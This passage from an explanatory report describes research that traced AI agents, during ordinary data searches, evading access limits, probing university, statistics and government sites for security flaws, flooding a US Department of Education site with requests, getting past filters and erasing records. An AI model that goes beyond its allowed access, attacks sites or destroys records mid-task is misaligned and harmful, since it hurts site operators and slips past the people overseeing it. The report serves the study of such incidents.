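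The researchers, from the group Transluce and several other organisations, traced this activity to at least March 6, 2026, about two months before the earliest previously reported agent incidents. In the first case, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a small program in a web address. Weaker evidence suggests that similar activity began in November 2025.

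The actual hacking attempts came later, between May 25 and June 21, when agents probed for security flaws at the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health institute. The logs from March show agents evading access limits, which is less serious, though Lemieux and Abouzeid date the probing for flaws to that month. None of the three attempts seems to have succeeded. The agents were doing ordinary data searches, so a company that looked for hacking only in its hacking tests would have missed these attempts.

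A follow-up paper, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes a search of a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in the same way. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including a crude attempt to get past its filters. The researchers told the department 100 days later, and it replied that it had seen no effect on its services. Failed attacks usually have no visible effect, so the department could not have detected this one by watching for disruptions.

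OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were behind the activity that the researchers link to two of the three attempts in the first study. Anthropic's search covered Claude transcripts, so the logs don't test it. They do show that the first incident to become public may not have been the first to happen. Similar logs could test a company's search if they revealed an intrusion by the company's own agents that the search had missed.

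Outside logs have gaps as well. Cable and colleagues could not see scans that users had marked as private. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a 48-hour examination of public data on the same activity, found that agents had got into some staging sites, which organisations use to test changes before publishing them. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had also reached sensitive data.
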